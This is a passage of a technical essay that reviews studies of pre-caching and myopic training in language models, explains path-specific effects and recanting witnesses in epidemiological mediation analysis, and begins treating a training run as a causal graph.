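To study the effect of scale, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million sequences from the Pile, a large text collection. They used pretrained models because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap increased with size. But the models had already learned whatever pre-caching ordinary training produces, so the myopic runs tested how well they could keep or replace it. The trend could mean that larger models rely more on pre-caching, or that myopic fine-tuning disrupts them more.

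Wu and colleagues also compared the two parts of the gradient at successive checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model. The part from immediate predictions was consistently larger than the part from later losses. This fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis, though the size of a gradient doesn't show which features it produces.

No replication of Rofin and colleagues' experiments appears to have been published yet. The closest follow-up to Wu and colleagues' work is by Monea and colleagues, whose transformer uses separate positions for making predictions and for storing information. They trained it at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and it had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size. The difference grew from 0.042 nats in the smallest model to 0.068 in the largest.

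Most of the growth came from the extra computation rather than from separating the jobs. Monea and colleagues also trained a control model with the same extra computation, in which the added positions handled both jobs. Its advantage over the standard transformer grew from 0.021 to 0.048 nats, and separating the jobs added about 0.02 nats at every size tested. Wu and colleagues estimated that preparing for later tokens worsens the immediate prediction by a similar amount, also about 0.02. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that this preparation interferes only slightly with predicting the next token.

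Researchers have also blocked gradients between layers instead of positions. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes dividing a transformer into blocks of layers and training each block on its own loss, with no gradient from the blocks above. With two blocks and 400 million parameters, the best version had a loss only 0.027 nats higher than ordinary training. With four blocks, the gap more than doubled. The first block alone predicted almost as well as the full stack, a pattern the paper calls "representation myopia". Lower layers, like early positions, seem to compute less that helps later computation when no gradient trains them to do so. Unlike the gap in Pythia, though, the four-block gap shrank when the model grew from 125 million to 400 million parameters.

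### Syntax and story position

The TinyStories experiment also tested which features need pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues labelled each token with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words, and used the ten most common labels of each kind as features. They added one broader feature, the token's position in the original story, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received excerpts with random starting points, so they could infer this position only from the content.

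Probes recovered the grammatical features about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. In all four layers of the ordinary models, the direct component also influenced these features more than the pre-cached component did. The ablation and the attribution method thus led to the same conclusion despite their different weaknesses, which makes this result one of the more convincing in the paper, at least for simple syntax in small models.

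The results for story position were different. The pre-cached influence was larger in the second and third layers, while the direct influence was larger in the first and, narrowly, in the fourth. The pre-cached influence appeared partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit using the feature had formed. A model might well track the stage of a story to prepare for later sentences, but this was the only high-level feature tested, so the result is weak evidence about such features in general.

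The tests' very small p-values also overstate the evidence. Rofin and colleagues measured influence at ten neighbouring positions in each of ten training runs, and the test statistics for story position are consistent with counting these as 100 separate observations. But neighbouring positions in one model share all their weights, so the measurements are not independent.

### Why Othello models represent irrelevant squares

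Othello allows a direct test of whether a feature's usefulness determines how a model learns it, because the same square matters on some boards and not on others. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer for 5,000 steps on 5.12 million random games. They called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

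They then computed the influence scores for 16 central squares at every fourth move. For each square, they used one probe direction but measured its progress separately on boards where the square was useful and on boards where it was not. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals.

| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
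| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Rofin and colleagues conclude that useless squares are harder to recover because they lack the direct component, and that the model still learns them because the other two components remain. The signs of the scores support this account, but their sizes suggest that pre-caching has a fairly small role. At the midpoints of the intervals, the combined score for useless squares is about 7.2. The shared component contributes about 6.4 and the pre-cached component 1.8, and a slightly negative direct component makes up the difference. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the shared component, which covers too many gradient paths to identify a single mechanism.

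The direct component for useless squares is also uncertain. Its interval includes zero but extends to 2.74, nearly as high as the interval for the pre-cached component, so the direct effect could be as large as the pre-cached one. This would be plausible, since learning to track a square on boards where it matters could easily improve the same direction on boards where it doesn't.

All these figures come from one training run, so the intervals can reflect variation between squares and positions but not between random seeds. Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual positions as quite noisy. The direct component seemed to lose importance relative to the pre-cached one later in the game, but the researchers want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

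They also trained a myopic Othello model, and probes recovered much less of the board from it than from the ordinary model. This difference may overstate the role of pre-caching, which seems larger here than in the influence scores. Myopic training was unstable and the model never matched the ordinary model's performance, so it may have represented the board poorly because it learned the whole task badly. Myopic training also removes more than the pre-cached component.

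Another problem with the definition of a useless square is that it tests squares one at a time. A move can be legal because it captures discs along two separate lines. Flipping a disc on one line may leave the move legal through the other, so squares on both lines count as useless. But a model that ignored both lines might get the move wrong. Some squares classed as useless may therefore be useful in combination, and part of the training signal for them could come from that.

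Rofin and colleagues propose that their result explains the fragile world model that Vafa and colleagues found. Vafa and colleagues' test gives each possible state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a model on a small sample of these labels, and repeats this with many labellings. If the model extrapolates from the true board, two games that lead to the same board should consistently get the same prediction, while games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Othello models tended to make similar predictions for different boards that allowed the same legal moves. A weaker direct signal for squares that don't affect the legal moves could produce this behaviour. But Rofin and colleagues measured how the features formed, not how their model extrapolates, so they did not test this last step. Running Vafa and colleagues' test on models trained with and without each component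 would do so.

It is also unclear how fragile the board representation is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched the models' features to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, which they consider strong evidence that the models learn the board layout. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, linear probes for the squares reached 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the probe directions and fitted new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. The model therefore had no second linear copy of the board at that layer. This helps attribution, because a score for one direction would miss any other copies.

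With an accuracy of 99.4%, few squares can be badly represented. Even if a third of all squares were useless and every error fell on them, the probes would still be right about 98% of the time on those squares. Rofin and colleagues' model was smaller than the ones in earlier work, and they scored their probes by correlation instead of accuracy, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference between useful and useless squares may be partly because their model hadn't finished learning the board. The remaining errors could also have little effect on probe accuracy but a large effect on how well a model learns a new task from a few examples. In that case, Vafa and colleagues' result and the high probe accuracies would both be valid.

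### A failed prediction about absent features

Rofin and colleagues explain features they already knew were there. Predicting which features will be absent is harder. A small independent study from 2026 tried this with transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters in seven domains, including Othello, Bach's music, flight data and city routes. Its author started from the hypothesis that a model represents a feature only if it needs the feature to predict the next token. For two domains, the author published predictions before training the models.

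In the maze navigation domain, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the author predicted that the starting cell would be missing late in the path. The prediction would fail if the probe scored 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. It did fail, with scores of 0.20 and 0.05. The author then weakened the hypothesis to allow for "carry-through", in which attention copies distinctive input tokens forward whether or not the model needs them.

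The other domain was web-server logs. Carry-through correctly predicted that the model would keep the size of the first response in a session. The author also predicted that a running count of large responses would be absent, because the model would have to compute it and did not need it. But the count's probe score was 0.29 above the untrained network's, and still 0.22 above after correcting for position in the session, which is correlated with the count.

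These failures are evidence against the simple hypothesis. They are consistent with Rofin and colleagues' account, which allows useless features to form through pre-caching or sharing, but they don't support it, because the study did not split the gradient. Carry-through could explain some of the features instead, since a token that attention copies forward needs no training signal of its own.

The author acknowledges that the models are tiny, that AI tools did much of the implementation, and that the correction for position was not part of the published plan. The two domains with advance predictions also had the weakest checks that the models had learned their task. The author gives carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test and does not claim that the results apply to large language models.

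### Code features and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues tested only one large language model, Gemma 2. They couldn't retrain it, so they used Q(w), the ratio of a feature's effect on later predictions to its effect on the immediate one. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 15 of the 2-billion-parameter version and kept the 14,565 whose removal had a noticeable effect.

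Q ranged from 0.002 to 13,711, and many of the features at both ends related to code. The ten highest included features for class and method definitions, control flow and function calls, and the ten lowest included features for references to scripts and stylesheets, compiler directives and the article "An". To test the pattern, Rofin and colleagues had one language model classify feature descriptions written by another, and labelled features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure as formal. Q varied more among the formal features. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm was 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the rest, so a typical deviation multiplies or divides Q by about 5 for formal features and by about 3.4 for others.

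Rofin and colleagues connect this to the need for pre-caching in tasks that resemble formal computation, such as parsing a program. The highest values may have a simpler explanation. In code, the next token is often almost certain, for example when the syntax requires a bracket. Removing a feature then barely changes the immediate prediction, and dividing by this near-zero change makes Q very large even if the effect on later tokens is ordinary. The filter removed features with little total effect, but it did not set a minimum for the immediate effect. Comparing features at tokens that are equally hard to predict would help distinguish the two explanations.

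A steering experiment gives some independent support for the link between high Q and code. Rofin and colleagues added individual feature directions to the residual stream while Gemma 2 generated text. Adding features with a high Q produced more code and punctuation than average, while adding features with a low Q had no such clear effect. This makes it less likely that the descriptions were wrong, but a feature can promote code without having formed through pre-caching.

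The last experiment tested whether pre-cached features are the ones that make later tokens predictable. Researchers can often decode a token several places ahead from a model's current activation, and pre-caching would be a natural explanation. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps used most. The correlation between Q and alignment was negative at every distance, whereas features with a high Q should have aligned best if pre-caching caused this look-ahead.

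Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It does suggest that a linear map predicts later tokens mostly from features that also help predict the next one. But the map must predict a specific later token from one activation, whereas the model can combine that activation with information from the tokens in between. A feature that tracks an open bracket may be of little use for predicting the token three places ahead, but essential for closing the bracket later. Such a feature would have a high Q and align poorly with the map, even though its function is to support later predictions.

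The amount of look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's hidden computation into a short code and measured how much information the code contained about later output. For text generated by a formal grammar, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, it also covered tokens further ahead, including the last one in the path. The measure can't identify which part of the training signal produced this information, but the difference between tasks shows that a result for ordinary text may not carry over to problems where the end of the answer constrains the beginning.

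## Path-specific effects in epidemiology and the conditions for knowing them

In the two-step example with the weight w, we could list every update and see which route the blocked path had acted through. Epidemiologists have no such list, and may know from a trial that a treatment works without knowing how much of its benefit passes through some intermediate condition. Since the early 1990s, they and other researchers have defined such effects in ways that hold even when causes interact, and have worked out when the effects can be determined from data.

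### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through aspirin. Aspirin is a mediator, meaning a variable on the path from a cause to an outcome.

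Let A be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 otherwise, M be 1 if the patient takes aspirin, and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. M(a) is the aspirin use the patient would have under treatment a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome under treatment a and aspirin use m. Y(a) is the outcome under treatment a when aspirin use follows naturally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients recover at these rates:

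| | Recovery without aspirin | Recovery with aspirin | Patients who take aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Drug | 40% | 80% | 70% |

Suppose also, for now, that patients' aspirin habits are unrelated to how they would respond to either medicine. Without the drug, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22% of patients recover. With it, 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68% do. The total effect is the difference, 46 percentage points.

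A doctor deciding whether to forbid aspirin during treatment needs a different quantity, the controlled direct effect. This is the drug's effect when everyone's aspirin use is the same. It is 20 points if nobody takes aspirin and 50 if everybody does.

The manufacturer might instead ask how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches, so that patients took aspirin only as often as they do without the drug. The answer is the natural direct effect, which compares Y(1, M(0)) with Y(0, M(0)). Y(1, M(0)) is a nested counterfactual, the outcome if a patient gets the drug but takes the aspirin they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. In the formulas below, E is the average over patients.

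| Effect | Formula | In the example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | 68 − 22 = 46 |
| Controlled direct, no aspirin | E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)] | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Controlled direct, aspirin for all | E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)] | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 48 − 22 = 26 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 27 − 22 = 5 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 31 points, 15 short of the total, because the drug and the extra aspirin have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Many researchers measure the indirect effect with the drug switched on, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. This gives 20 points and makes the two effects add up to the total, but only because it counts the whole interaction as indirect.

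There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding aspirin fixed blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one open, but the direct route has no variable we could hold fixed to do the reverse. Holding the drug itself fixed would block both routes. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't measure mediation either. With aspirin for all, the difference is 46 − 50 = −4, which would suggest that the extra aspirin did harm, although aspirin raises the recovery rate both with and without the drug. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, accepts this difference as a guide to policy, since it is the part of the drug's effect that would disappear if everyone took aspirin.

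### Switching a cause on along some paths only

Pearl avoids the problem by switching off paths instead of fixing variables. In a causal model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes. To find the effect along a chosen set of paths, we set A to 1 and let the change spread along the arrows in those paths. Along every other arrow, the equations use the values the variables would have had with A at 0. The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect.

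*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it matters to separate the paths. Good prenatal care (A) may reduce the risk of preterm birth (Y) by preventing preeclampsia (M), a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Yet earlier analyses found that care raised the risk through preeclampsia. A possible explanation is that care also persuades women to stop smoking (R), and that withdrawal symptoms make preeclampsia worse. The natural indirect effect through preeclampsia combines the paths A → M → Y and A → R → M → Y, so harm along the second path could hide a benefit along the first.

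The effect along A → M → Y alone is

E[Y(1, R(1), M(1, R(1)))] − E[Y(1, R(1), M(0, R(1)))]

In both terms, women receive care and smoke as much as they would with it. The terms differ only in the arrow from care to preeclampsia, which is on in the first and off in the second.

### From definitions to data

To observe Y(1, M(0)) for one patient, we would have to leave the patient untreated, record how much aspirin they take, and then go back in time and treat them while holding their aspirin use at that level. Comparing two randomised groups doesn't solve this, because the untreated group shows how many people take aspirin without the drug, but not which members of the treated group would have done so.

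Researchers therefore have to combine information from different groups, which requires assumptions. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, set them out in detail. For a single mediator, they come to this:

- Consistency. A patient's recorded outcome is the one that the definitions assign to the treatment and aspirin use the patient actually had. This can fail if "took aspirin" covers very different doses.
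- No unmeasured confounding of any link. After adjustment for measured background variables, nothing else influences both the drug and aspirin use, both the drug and recovery, or both aspirin use and recovery. Randomising the drug takes care of the links that start from it, but patients still choose their own aspirin.
- No confounder of the mediator and the outcome that the exposure itself affects. Smoking violates this in the prenatal example.
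- Cross-world independence. Among patients with the same background, the aspirin a patient would take *without* the drug is unrelated to how the patient would fare *with* the drug at a given level of aspirin.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) adds positivity, which requires that the relevant combinations occur. If every treated patient took aspirin, no data would show how the drug works without aspirin.

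Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, show where each assumption enters the calculation. With sums over the two values of m,

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σ P(Y(1, m) = 1 and M(0) = m)

= Σ P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m)

= Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

The first line is the definition. The second needs cross-world independence, because it replaces a joint probability with a product. The third needs consistency and no confounding, which let us estimate both factors from observed groups. In the drug example, this gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%, as in the table.

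Without cross-world independence, the data are compatible with a wide range of natural direct effects. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) gives a formula for the limits of this range when the mediator and the outcome have two values each. In the drug example, the limits are −2 and 38 points. The effect reaches the upper limit if the drug and aspirin work together for everyone who would take aspirin without the drug, and if no one who recovers on the drug alone would take aspirin without the drug. A trial that randomised both the drug and aspirin wouldn't narrow the range, however many patients it had.

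### The dispute over cross-world independence

Pearl derives cross-world independence from a structural equation model. In such a model, each variable depends on its direct causes and its own background factors, which are independent of other variables' background factors. If nothing hidden influences both aspirin use and recovery, cross-world independence seems to follow. Robins and his co-authors prefer models that assume independence only within a single hypothetical world, because an experiment could in principle check that assumption.

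Robins and colleagues use an imaginary pair of studies of river blindness to answer those who argue that no realistic process would satisfy the weaker model and violate the stronger one. Participants in a trial (A = 1) randomly receive the drug ivermectin or a placebo and have access to a clinic that treats a harmful immune reaction to the drug. People outside the trial (A = 0) decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin and have no access to the clinic.

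Suppose that some people are more willing than others to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial, willingness influences who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on eyesight, because there is no clinic. Inside the trial, it influences who accepts treatment at the clinic, but ivermectin is assigned at random. Willingness therefore doesn't confound the relation between ivermectin and eyesight in either group. But Y(1, M(0)) combines the ivermectin choices people would make outside the trial with the clinic treatment they would accept inside it, and willingness affects both. The formula then gives the wrong answer, and no experiment that assigns only A and M can reveal the error.

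This means that experimental results alone can't justify assuming cross-world independence, though it doesn't show that the assumption usually fails. A researcher has to defend the assumption with knowledge of how the system works.

### The recanting witness

Even with independent background factors, some path-specific effects remain out of reach. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found a simple test for them. The smallest graph that fails it has four variables. A affects R, and R affects Y both directly and through V:

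A → R → Y

A → R → V → Y

To isolate the effect along the path through V, we need V to respond to R(1), the value R takes with treatment, while Y responds directly to R(0), the value R takes without treatment. Avin and colleagues call a variable that must respond to treatment along one path but not another a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

To compute the effect, we need to know how often each combination of R(0) and R(1) occurs in the same patient. Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same results in every experiment to prove that we can't learn this from experiments. We can describe the models as two populations, each with three equally common types of patient.

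| Patient type | R(0) and R(1) in population 1 | R(0) and R(1) in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| II | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| III | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 in two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients, and V takes the value of R. Y is 1 if either R or V is 1, and otherwise is 1 with probability one half. An experimenter who assigns the treatment at random, or sets R and V directly, will get the same results from both populations. Group results show nothing about R beyond these proportions.

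If V receives the treated value of R while Y's direct input keeps the untreated value, the two populations give different results. In population 1, every patient has R = 1 in exactly one of the two conditions, so one of these values is always 1 and Y is 1 for everyone. In population 2, both values are 0 for patients of type III. Half of these patients get Y = 1 from the coin, so Y is 1 for five sixths of the population. Without treatment, Y is 1 for five sixths of each population. The effect along the path through V is therefore 1/6 in population 1 and zero in population 2, although no experiment on groups could distinguish the populations. We could distinguish them if we could run the same individual under both conditions with everything else unchanged, which is impossible for patients but possible for a training run.

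The general test for whether experiments can identify a path-specific effect works on any causal graph. We look for a variable, other than the cause, that the cause reaches along chosen arrows and that has one onward path to the outcome in the chosen set and another outside it. Experiments can't identify the effect if such a variable exists, but they can if none exists and no hidden factor influences more than one variable. Every effect that passes the test is equivalent to one that switches only arrows leaving the cause.

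Small differences in the graph can determine whether a path-specific effect is identifiable. In another of Avin and colleagues' examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. This effect is not identifiable because pneumonia is a recanting witness, affecting survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

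Linear models without interactions are an exception. In these models, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, so it doesn't depend on the joint distribution of R(0) and R(1). Assuming such a model is a strong restriction. It rules out the threshold in the two-population example, where a single 1 is enough to reach it.

Repeated treatments create more opportunities for conflict between paths. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026), which also covers multiple mediators, defines a variable as a recanting witness if two of its onward paths need different values of at least one treatment. Miles considers it extremely unlikely that anything like the natural indirect effect can be identified when exposure varies over time, although some other path-specific effects can.

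### Alcohol and blood pressure in Izhevsk

One response to a recanting witness is to keep the original question and try every value of the missing quantity. Daniel and colleagues did this with data on 1,275 men from Izhevsk, Russia, to study how heavy drinking, defined by a threshold of 10 litres of pure alcohol a year, raises systolic blood pressure. Their mediators were body mass index (BMI) and GGT, a liver enzyme in the blood. BMI affects GGT, so drinking has four routes to blood pressure: through BMI alone, through GGT alone, through both, and through neither.

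BMI is a recanting witness for the paths that pass through it. Computing their effects requires knowing how closely a man's BMI if he drank heavily would correlate with his BMI if he did not. The data contain no information about this, so Daniel and colleagues repeated the analysis with correlations ranging from zero to perfect, after adjusting for age, socio-economic status and smoking.

| Route | Estimated effect on blood pressure (mmHg) | 95% confidence limits |
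|---|---|---|
| All routes | 7.63 | 3.89 to 11.37 |
| GGT alone | 2.85 to 3.10 | Lower 1.05 to 1.43, upper 4.31 to 5.06 |
| Neither BMI nor GGT | 5.07 to 5.25 | Lower 1.35 to 1.48, upper 8.76 to 9.03 |

The estimates are ranges because interactions allow several definitions of each effect. There was little evidence of an effect through BMI, either alone or together with GGT. The other two routes add up to slightly more than the total, so the combined estimate for the BMI paths must be slightly negative.

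The unknown correlation made hardly any difference to the results. Daniel and colleagues found only weak evidence of interactions, and without interactions the correlation can hardly affect the results. The finding is therefore reassuring about this dataset, but it is little evidence of how well the method works in harder cases.

The study's coarse measure of drinking may be a bigger problem. It recorded drinking only as heavy or not, while GGT is a good indicator of how much someone drinks. Among men in the same category, those with higher GGT may have drunk more. Some of alcohol's direct effect would then appear to pass through GGT, and the 3 mmHg estimate would be too high. Changing the assumed correlation between the two worlds would not correct this.

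### Interventional effects

Other responses replace the question with one that data can answer. Interventional effects don't give each patient the aspirin that this particular patient would have taken. They use a random draw, G(a), from the aspirin use of similar patients under treatment a. The indirect effect becomes

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

The draw depends only on group frequencies, so researchers can estimate this effect without assuming cross-world independence, even when there is a recanting witness. They still need measurements of the confounders.

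Miles shows that an interventional indirect effect need not reflect a mechanism in any individual. Suppose that the drug gives half of all patients headaches, and that these patients take aspirin, which does nothing for them. The other half never take aspirin, but would recover if they combined it with the drug. Nobody recovers otherwise, and the measured background variables don't reveal which group a patient is in. The drug then has no indirect or total effect on anyone. But if patients on the drug are assigned aspirin at random, at the rate it is used under the drug, half of each group gets it and a quarter of all patients recover. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points.

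Miles proposes the sharp null criterion, which requires a measure of mediation to be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. Interventional effects meet it only under stronger assumptions, and under most of those he considers, the natural effect is identifiable anyway. The interventional direct and indirect effects also don't add up to the ordinary total effect. In this example, they add up to 25 points, but the total effect is zero.

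Interventional effects can still be useful. A health service that could change how common aspirin use is among patients, without regard to individual habits, would want exactly this quantity. Nguyen and colleagues group it with the effects of other hypothetical policies, such as a modified programme that no longer targets a certain mediator. It is not, however, the share of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin.

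### Separable effects

Robins and colleagues avoid nested counterfactuals by dividing the treatment instead of manipulating the mediator. Their main example is smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. A cigarette contains nicotine (N) and other harmful substances (O). In existing data the two always go together, since smokers get both and non-smokers get neither. But a nicotine-free cigarette would separate them, and its effect is

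E[Y(N = 0, O = 1)] − E[Y(N = 0, O = 0)]

Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, that the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure, and that nothing unmeasured confounds blood pressure and heart attacks. The formula for the natural direct effect then also gives the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, although no one in the data has smoked one. Unlike a claim about the natural direct effect, this prediction could be proved wrong by a future trial.

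The same approach applies to the river blindness example, where joining the trial changes both how people get ivermectin and whether they have a clinic. A third study could separate these changes by offering the clinic to people who still choose for themselves whether to take ivermectin. It would measure Y(1, M(0)) directly and show that the formula was wrong.

Separable effects are the effects of a treatment's parts. They match the effects along particular paths only if each part acts along its own path, and some treatments have no such parts. Splitting the treatment doesn't help when the paths of interest separate only after a recanting witness. In the four-variable graph, any part of A that changes the recanting witness R changes it for both onward paths.

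### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz proposed a remedy for this case in 2023. Wherever the definition requires two conflicting values of the witness in one patient, his method keeps one and replaces the other with a recanting twin, a random draw from the witness's distribution among similar patients. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the idea from on-off treatments to policies that shift each person's treatment level.

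The method divides the total effect into one effect for each of the four paths through two mediators, plus a fifth term that is zero if there is no recanting witness. It preserves more of the individual mechanism than ordinary interventional effects do, because each patient keeps their own values along the path of interest. If every patient has at least one link in the path that has no effect, the path's effect is zero.

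The twin effect can still differ in size and sign from the path-specific effect. In the two-population example, suppose we draw the direct input from R to Y at random from its untreated distribution and let V follow each patient's own R. When V follows the treated value, both inputs are 0 with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so Y is 1 with probability 8/9. When V follows the untreated value, Y is 1 with probability 17/18. The twin effect is the difference, −1/18. It is the same in both populations, as it must be if experiments can reveal it, but the path-specific effect was 1/6 in one population and zero in the other.

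Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, simulated how often this happens. When all variables were continuous, the twin and natural effects ranked the paths differently in 37.5% of settings. They had opposite signs in 8.1% of settings for the path through the witness alone and in 18.8% for the path through the witness and the mediator. With a binary witness and outcome, the rankings differed in 56.2% of settings and the signs in 24.1% and 36.7%, respectively, though effects with opposite signs were usually less than 0.05 apart.

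These rates depend on the simulated settings, which Le and colleagues didn't choose to match any real application, so the pattern behind them is more informative. Disagreements about ranking became more common as the correlation between the witness's treated and untreated values became more negative. No experiment on groups can measure this correlation. The fifth term, which researchers can estimate, didn't predict the disagreements. If the outcome is linear and the witness and mediator don't interact, the two kinds of effect are identical.

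### Proximal methods

Two methods from 2026 deal with missing measurements. Both estimate the effect along A → M → Y, the path that avoids the witness. The witness then takes only one value per patient, so the recanting-witness problem doesn't arise, but earlier methods still required researchers to measure the witness and most of the confounders. Proximal methods replace an unmeasured variable with two measured proxies, one that may be related to the treatment and one that may be related to the outcome. If the proxies carry enough information about the unmeasured variable, researchers can correct for it using the proxies' relation to each other and to the other data.

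Bai and colleagues use proxies for hidden confounders. In the prenatal example, the confounders might be exposure to violence or racism, which could affect care, smoking, preeclampsia and preterm birth but are missing from the birth records. The method still assumes cross-world independence among women with the same values of the hidden confounders, so it does not resolve the dispute over that assumption.

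Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, allow the witness itself to be hidden. They studied how a college-preparatory track at high school affects adult wages through test scores, with traits such as self-discipline as the hidden witness. When those traits were set to the values they would have on the college track, the path through test scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 5.20). When they were set to the values they would have on the general track, the same path lowered wages by $3.47 (0.46 to 6.47). They suggest that higher test scores may not raise wages without matching non-cognitive skills.

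The choice of proxies is another possible explanation. One set consisted of lateness, absence from school and time spent on homework. The method is valid only if the hidden traits, the school track and the measured background variables fully explain any relation between these proxies and test scores. But students who do more homework probably learn more, whatever their self-discipline. If so, this condition fails, and either estimate could be wrong, even in its sign.

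## A training run as a causal graph: which effects can be computed

Training is a computer program. We know every equation in it and, with good enough records, can run it again from the same starting point. Epidemiologists can't do this with a patient, and they have to make several assumptions only for that reason. If we write a training run as a causal graph, we can work out which of those assumptions we don't need.

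### The equations of a run

Researchers apply causal graphs to the computation inside a trained network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for example, treats a transformer's computation as a causal graph in which an intervention replaces one internal value with another. In a causal graph of training, the nodes are the weights at successive steps.

Suppose the training signal has two components, A and B. Each has a switch, a or b, which is 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off. With plain gradient descent, the equations are

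θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(a·Aₜ + b·Bₜ)

F = f(final θ)

Aₜ and Bₜ are the gradients that the two components produce at step t, given the current weights and batch. F is the strength of the feature in the finished network, measured, for instance, by the accuracy of a probe. The starting weights, the batches and the random seed are the background factors, and they determine everything else. If a model trains on its own outputs, the batches also depend on earlier weights, so the graph needs arrows from the weights to later batches.

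Most optimisers also store information from earlier steps, which the graph must include. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys how a training step depends on the run's history. Besides the weights, it lists the optimiser's running averages, the data order and any statistics the network stores between batches. Two runs with equal weights but different Adam averages will usually take different next steps. Each node should therefore hold this full state, although we will keep calling it "the weights".

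The switch for A affects the feature only through the weights. A change that A makes to the weights carries over to the end of the run, because later steps add to the existing weights. It also alters B's later gradients, because the program computes them at the current weights. To isolate the effect of A's own updates, we need the weights to carry A's changes forward while B's updates stay as they would have been with A off. This makes the weights a recanting witness. If we could only compare groups of runs with A on and A off, we couldn't identify the effect without further assumptions.

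### An example with two weights

Suppose two weights, u and v, both start at 0, and the feature is u + v. At the first step, component A adds 1 to u. At the second step, component B adds the current value of u to v, which is the gradient descent update for the loss −uv with a learning rate of 1. Both weights end at 1, so the feature is 2.

Each update moves the feature by 1, so an influence score that counts this movement is 1 for both A and B. But without A, u stays at 0 and B adds nothing, so the feature is 0. Removing A therefore lowers the feature by 2, while removing B lowers it by 1.

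To separate A's two routes, we record B's update in the original run and replay it in a run without A. The table shows all the combinations.

| A's update | B's update | u | v | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | +1, as computed with A on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left out | +1, as computed with A on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Included | 0, as computed with A off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left out | 0, as computed with A off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

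If we leave out A's update but replay B's, the feature falls from 2 to 1. If we then recompute B's update without A's, the feature falls from 1 to 0. Half of A's total effect comes from its own update and half from its effect on B's.

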